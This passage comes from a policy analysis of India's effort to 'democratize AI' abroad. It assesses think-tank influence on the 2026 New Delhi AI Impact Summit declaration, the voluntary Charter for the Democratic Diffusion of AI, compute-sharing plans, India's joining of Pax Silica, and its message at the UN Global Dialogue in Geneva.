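| Build AI on open digital public infrastructure | Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI (a loose match) |
| Plan AI together with energy and water | Principles for efficient AI and infrastructure playbook |
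| Form coalitions of middle powers and Global South states | None |

Five of the seven have some counterpart in the declaration, but that doesn't show that ORF influenced it. ORF had chosen subjects "aligned with the Summit's priorities", and its first event was about the summit's agenda and expected outcomes. An event on skills, held for a summit that has a working group on skills, will probably produce a recommendation about skills, and the declaration would have covered skills without ORF's events. The later events also had little time to have any effect. The last was on 29 January, and EU governments had a nearly final draft of the declaration by 10 February.

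Proposals that the summit's themes did not already contain provide a fairer test. Participants in Cairo wanted a Global AI Infrastructure Fund and a Multilingual AI Fund, to keep rich countries and large companies from monopolizing computing power and models. Those in Johannesburg proposed an AI Transparency Forum modelled on the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates national financial regulators. None of these came out of the declaration. The proposals would have needed money or a new institution, and the declaration committed no one to either, so their absence does not show that officials ignored ORF in particular.

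At least one of ORF's ideas seems to have come from the government. The report recommends that India become the world's "use-case capital", the place where people find practical uses for AI, instead of trying to build the most powerful models. Its endnotes cite a January 2026 news story in which MeitY's top civil servant had already said India could be this. Nilekani had been using the phrase too, and said at the summit that he had "always" done so.

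### The Global Technology Summit

The foreign ministry had a more suitable conference than Raisina for thinking about AI: Carnegie India's Global Technology Summit, which deals only with technology and its politics. The 2023 edition ran from 4 to 6 December and finished six days before GPAI's summit opened in the same city. According to Carnegie Endowment's *2023 Global Technology Summit* (2023), the first day was about DPI and AI, and much of the third was about AI regulation, computing power, military uses and skills.

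One of its panels discussed whether countries could agree on a common approach to AI without holding the technology back. The Carnegie Endowment lists Abhishek Singh of MeitY and Seth Center, an acting US special envoy for technology, among the speakers. Officials from two GPAI members were therefore publicly discussing GPAI's subject just before its ministers met. Six days was probably too short to change a ministerial declaration, so the timing does not prove influence here either. It was still a better time to compare positions than Raisina, which took place ten weeks after the ministers' meeting.

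The two conferences also share many speakers. Jaishankar gave the inaugural address at the technology summit in April 2025, three weeks after Raisina, and ORF's Samir Saran sat on the panel that followed (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). Nilekani gave a keynote on AI. Raisina can add a different audience. Foreign ministers and military chiefs who would have little reason to attend a technology conference come to Delhi to talk about Ukraine or trade, and while there can hear what India is doing about AI.

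## What does India mean by democratizing AI, and does it speak for the Global South?

In Indian usage, "democratizing AI" means spreading the means to build and use AI to more people and more countries. The clearest official definition is in the Government of India's *Administrative Circular* (2025), which the AI Impact Summit's secretariat sent out before the working group on the subject first met. It lists four resources: computing power, datasets, foundation models (large general-purpose models that others can adapt) and skilled people. The secretariat wanted countries to see these as "shared global Public Goods".

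Indian officials often add a fifth element, a say in how AI develops. Saurabh Garg, the senior civil servant who chaired the group, told a summit session that most countries wanted "agency in AI" as well as access to it (transcript in Digital Watch, *Building Public Interest AI Catalytic Funding for Equitable Compute Access*, 2026).

The phrase also describes a policy within India. *Democratising Access to AI Infrastructure* (Jain, 2025), a white paper from the office of the government's principal scientific adviser, is mainly about Indians who lack access because a few global firms and big cities have most of the resources. The office says the paper is not formal policy. The domestic and international aims can support each other, but giving students in small Indian towns cheap computing time does not help students in countries such as Malawi.

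India has so far done much more to democratize AI at home than abroad. The domestic figures below come from the Press Information Bureau and ANI's *Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models, Approves 237 Compute Projects* (2026). GPUs are the chips that run most AI.

| Part of the message | Within India | For other countries |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power | Over 38,000 subsidized GPUs | A planned sharing platform, MAITRI |
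| Data | More than 9,500 datasets on a national platform | Also planned for MAITRI |
| Models in local languages | Bhashini, a public language service, and support for 20 Indian foundation models | An agreement between Bhashini and a university in Nepal |
| Skills | Support for 13,500 students and researchers | Voluntary principles and a playbook |
| A say in the rules | – | Kenya and Egypt as co-chairs of the working group |

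Language is probably where India has the most useful experience to share. Singh and colleagues explain in one of their Carnegie India essays why translation alone is not enough. A model with little training in a language can give a fluent answer that rests on another culture's assumptions, and a farmer asking about crops or local law may have no way to notice. They also cite research in Africa, where native speakers found digitized versions of their languages alien because the text came largely from government documents and legislation. India's Bhashini has instead built open datasets with contributions from the public. African researchers do similar work through their own project, Masakhane, so India would be a partner in work already under way there.

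### Digital public infrastructure as a model

India's template for democratizing AI is its digital public infrastructure (DPI), in which the state provides a common layer, such as Aadhaar or UPI, and banks, companies and public agencies build services on top of it. Garg, who used to work on Aadhaar's technology, wants to apply the same principles to AI. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Advancing safe and beneficial AI adoption in Global Majority countries* calls India's DPI a "credible model" for making datasets, models and software interfaces widely available.

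The comparison works well for software and data, because an extra user costs almost nothing, but badly for chips, because two countries cannot use the same hour on a GPU. Digital public infrastructure (DPI) can help a government deliver an AI service to millions of people, but someone still has to supply the hardware and, in many cases, the underlying model.

Shikoh Gitau, who heads the Kenyan technology company Qhala, estimated at the summit that Africa needs 2.5 million GPU hours a year and has access to about 5% of that. By August 2026 the Indian government had approved 9.3 million subsidized GPU hours for 237 projects under its domestic scheme. That is more than three times Gitau's estimate of Africa's annual need, so even a modest share of India's capacity would make a noticeable difference in Africa.

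Shaun Seow of the Philanthropy Asia Alliance told the same session that delays of 50 to 100 milliseconds made it impractical to share computing power between countries as far apart as India and Indonesia. Many countries also require data to stay within their borders. These data rules are the more serious obstacle, because the delay matters for some live services but much less for training a model, which can run for days without anyone waiting for a reply.

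India's actual exports have been smaller and mostly know-how. In June 2026 Bhashini and Kathmandu University agreed to collaborate on language AI and multilingual digital public infrastructure (DPI), according to Indiablooms' *India, Nepal partner on language AI, digital public infrastructure under new MoU* (2026). In October India took part as one of ten pilot countries in the AI for Good Lab of the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency. Prokerala's *India partners as pilot country with ITU to bridge AI gap* (2026) reports that India is offering its approach to shared computing, open datasets and DPI. Adalat AI, an Indian courtroom tool, is being tested in African countries with a similar common-law tradition.

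### The charter and what came of it

The working group's main product was the Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI. More than 30 countries and several international organizations took part in the group, which India chaired alongside Kenya and Egypt. The notes to the podcast *Can AI Resources Be Democratized?* (Singh and Garg, 2026) describe the process as "bottom-up rather than top-down". India did consult widely, including through bilateral talks, and heard repeated worries about dependence on foreign platforms. But it also set the terms of the discussion. Its secretariat wrote the opening problem statement, scheduled a 90-minute online meeting for 6 November 2025, three months before the summit, and gave governments one more week to send written comments.

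The summit declaration, published by India's Ministry of External Affairs, describes the charter as a "voluntary and non-binding framework" to promote access to basic AI resources, support innovation that suits local needs and strengthen "resilient AI ecosystems". It says this work should respect national laws. The description mentions no money, computing capacity or deadline.

The declaration only takes note of the charter. Harvard's Ash Center's *India the Olympics of AI* overstates the charter's support by reporting that the declaration's signatories endorsed it. Singh and colleagues count 25 countries and international organizations that endorsed the charter, barely a quarter of the number that signed the declaration. They do not name the 25, so it is unclear how many are developing countries.

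The group also proposed MAITRI, the voluntary platform in the table above. The name means friendship in Hindi and stands for Multi-Stakeholder AI for Trusted and Resilient Infrastructure. Garg said countries could adopt and adapt the platform, and use it to find affordable computing time, datasets and open models. In May 2026 he said the real work was only beginning, and there has been no public sign of a launch since.

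The Global AI Impact Commons, another product of the summit, has made more progress. It is a repository of working AI projects, with details of the money, staff and technology each one needed. Singh and colleagues, whose institute helped to build it, say it still needs a permanent home and stable funding. They also suggest adding failed projects, which would make it more useful to a ministry deciding what to buy.

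At the summit, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for a $3 billion fund for skills, data and affordable computing power in developing countries, according to the South Centre's *Leading Global AI Governance from Outcomes to Impact* (2026). Contributions to the fund would be voluntary. He had already proposed the idea to the General Assembly in 2025.

### How far does India's reach extend?

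India was the first developing country to host a summit in the series, and it used the position to change what the summit discussed. A brief published by the South Centre, an intergovernmental organization of developing countries, credits the summit with putting their needs at the centre of the discussion. One of the brief's two authors is based in New Delhi. Support also came from the Gulf, in an editorial in the Emirati newspaper The National, *The New Delhi Declaration will help the Global South fight AI colonialism* (2026).

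India did try to involve other countries. Before the summit it was holding talks with 25 Global South countries, according to *How India's Bhashini Platform Is Making AI Accessible for Everyone*. The Carnegie Endowment's *Global Technology Summit Innovation Dialogue 2025 Report* records that each of the seven working groups had foreign co-chairs. Deepali Khanna of the Rockefeller Foundation made a different argument for Indian leadership, that India's public computing scheme shows a developing country can build this kind of infrastructure itself. That argument holds for a country of India's size but is less encouraging for a small one.

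The list of governments that endorsed the declaration gives a rough measure of India's reach.

| Region | Endorsed | UN members |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | 27 | 27 |
| South Asia, including India | 6 | 8 |
| Southeast Asia | 5 | 11 |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 13 | 33 |
| Africa | 12 | 54 |
| Pacific islands | 1 | 12 |

Every EU member endorsed the New Delhi declaration, but fewer than a quarter of African states did. Nigeria, which Gitau ranks first in African demand for computing power, did not endorse it, and neither did South Africa. The African Union Commission also did not, although it had endorsed the Paris statement in 2025. In Latin America, Brazil and Mexico endorsed the declaration, but Argentina did not. Governments that did not endorse it have not necessarily rejected it, since some have few diplomats to spare for AI and may never have got round to it. Still,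 the list of endorsers does not look like a bloc led by India.

India's push to widen membership of the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI) is a fair answer to anyone who calls the body a rich countries' club, but Senegal is still the only African member.

### India's own interests

India is an unusual member of the Global South because it has so much data-centre capacity. Two officials of the IndiaAI Mission wrote that developing nations must move from being "AI takers" to "AI makers", according to The Statesman's *India AI Summit pushes 'democratic diffusion' of technology*. They noted that low-income countries have less than 0.1% of the world's data-centre capacity. India has about 3%, according to Singh and colleagues. The figures come from different sources, but they suggest that India has at least thirty times as much capacity as all the low-income countries together.

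India is also seeking large investments in its own data centres. At the summit Reliance, ORF's largest donor, pledged $110 billion over seven years for data centres, and Adani, another Indian conglomerate, promised $100 billion by 2035. Google announced a $15 billion AI hub in Visakhapatnam. India's government has offered a long tax holiday to cloud companies that use Indian data centres. None of this is improper, but India is competing for investment with the countries it speaks for. Other countries could still benefit if India ends up with capacity to rent out.

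Some critics think the whole message is too timid. Deccan Herald's pre-summit opinion piece *AI summit democratisation must mean power not just access* made the argument in its title. Brookings' *What got lost in the global AI summit circuit* cites an analysis of the programme that found little room for questions about who holds power over AI and who profits from it. Vilas Dhar, president of the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, compared "AI diffusion" to trickle-down economics because it assumes technology built in a few places will eventually benefit everyone else. He also asked whether poor countries should buy computing power before their people have reliable energy.

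Garg talks of agency and emphasizes open models that countries can adapt without becoming dependent on a supplier. In principle, this is a good answer to the criticism. But the charter's stated purposes are access, innovation and resilience, and under it no company or government has to give up anything.

### Pax Silica and American chips

On 20 February 2026, the last day of the summit, India joined Pax Silica, an American initiative to build secure supply chains for the technology behind AI. The US State Department had launched it the previous December, according to Arab News' *India joins US-led initiative to build secure technology supply chains powering AI* (2026). Bhandari had thought India would probably join, but not so quickly (*India Signs the Pax Silica*, 2026).

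S. Krishnan of the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY) signed for India when it joined the Pax Silica Initiative. According to Joseph's *India joins Pax Silica Initiative at India AI Impact Summit 2026*, he and two American officials also signed a joint statement on an "India-US AI Opportunity Partnership". After a week of promoting AI for all countries, the ministry had signed India up to a smaller group led by the United States.

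India has practical reasons for this. The GPUs in its public computing scheme come from five American companies: Nvidia, Intel, AMD, Amazon's cloud business and Google, according to Business Standard's *Successful GPU bidders likely to offer compute capacity to global firms* (2026). Even deals with other partners can depend on American technology. *India-UAE pact challenges dominance of American tech giants* (Ghosh, 2026) describes an agreement for the Emirati company G42 to deploy a supercomputer in India, but the machine will run on chips from Cerebras, another American firm.

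Garg responds to the charge of dependence in Digital Watch's *Democratizing AI Building Trustworthy Systems for Everyone* (2026), arguing that countries do not need to control every layer of AI and should concentrate on governance and building capable institutions. An expert quoted by Arab News argued that joining Pax Silica gives Delhi a chance to help shape the global AI order. Bhandari adds in the Carnegie India essays that India may be offered worse terms as frontier AI grows, so it should build bargaining power now, for example in chip packaging and testing.

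These are convincing reasons for India to sign, but they don't much help Bhutan, which has no comparable market or industry to bargain with. Bhutan's lack of any AI infrastructure came up at Raisina two weeks later. Signing also has a political drawback for India, which now has more to lose by disagreeing with the United States, its main supplier of chips. At the summit, the United States strongly opposed any mechanism for governing AI globally, while India says it wants developing countries to share in making global rules.

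### From New Delhi to Geneva

India's first chance to take the message to a body open to every country was the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. The General Assembly had set up the forum in August 2025, along with a scientific panel of 40 experts, which presented its first report at the Geneva meeting.

Kirti Vardhan Singh, a junior foreign minister, said on India's behalf that countries in the Global South must close their "glaring capacity gaps" before they can participate meaningfully in AI governance, according to Prokerala's *India remains committed to shape safe AI future* (2026). He called for human oversight, human rights and protection against misuse, and said the New Delhi summit had reflected these principles. Some of the summit's speeches may have reflected them, but its declaration mentions none of the three. He was also optimistic in calling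 the Dialogue a "deciding forum", since its mandate is to discuss cooperation and share good practices.

India's themes were present in Geneva. Guterres asked for greater access for the billions of people whom AI has left out, and participants talked about bridging the digital divide. But the UN was working on unequal access well before the New Delhi summit, so the overlap does not show that India put it on the agenda. Xinhua's *Global conference calls for building inclusive, beneficial AI governance system* (2026) mentions neither India nor the charter in its account of the outcome, though this is weak evidence against Indian influence because a Chinese state news agency has little reason to advertise Indian diplomacy.

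Two civil society coalitions also claimed to speak for the Global South. In the Association for Progressive Communications' *Joint statement issued by the Global Digital Justice Forum* (2026), they asked the Dialogue for a "Global South-led AI paradigm" based on human rights and respect for environmental limits. This was considerably more than India had asked governments to endorse in February.

The Dialogue meets again in New York in May 2027, and Switzerland will host the next AI summit in Geneva the same year. One of the Carnegie India essays predicts that India's focus on development will be "difficult to walk back". Another suggests that the Swiss start talks on an international institution, similar to the CERN physics laboratory, that would audit AI models independently. Testing is expensive, and mostly large companies and state-backed institutes can afford it. Such an institution could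 give developing countries a way to check the systems they import, and would return safety to the summit agenda as a question of who has access to testing.
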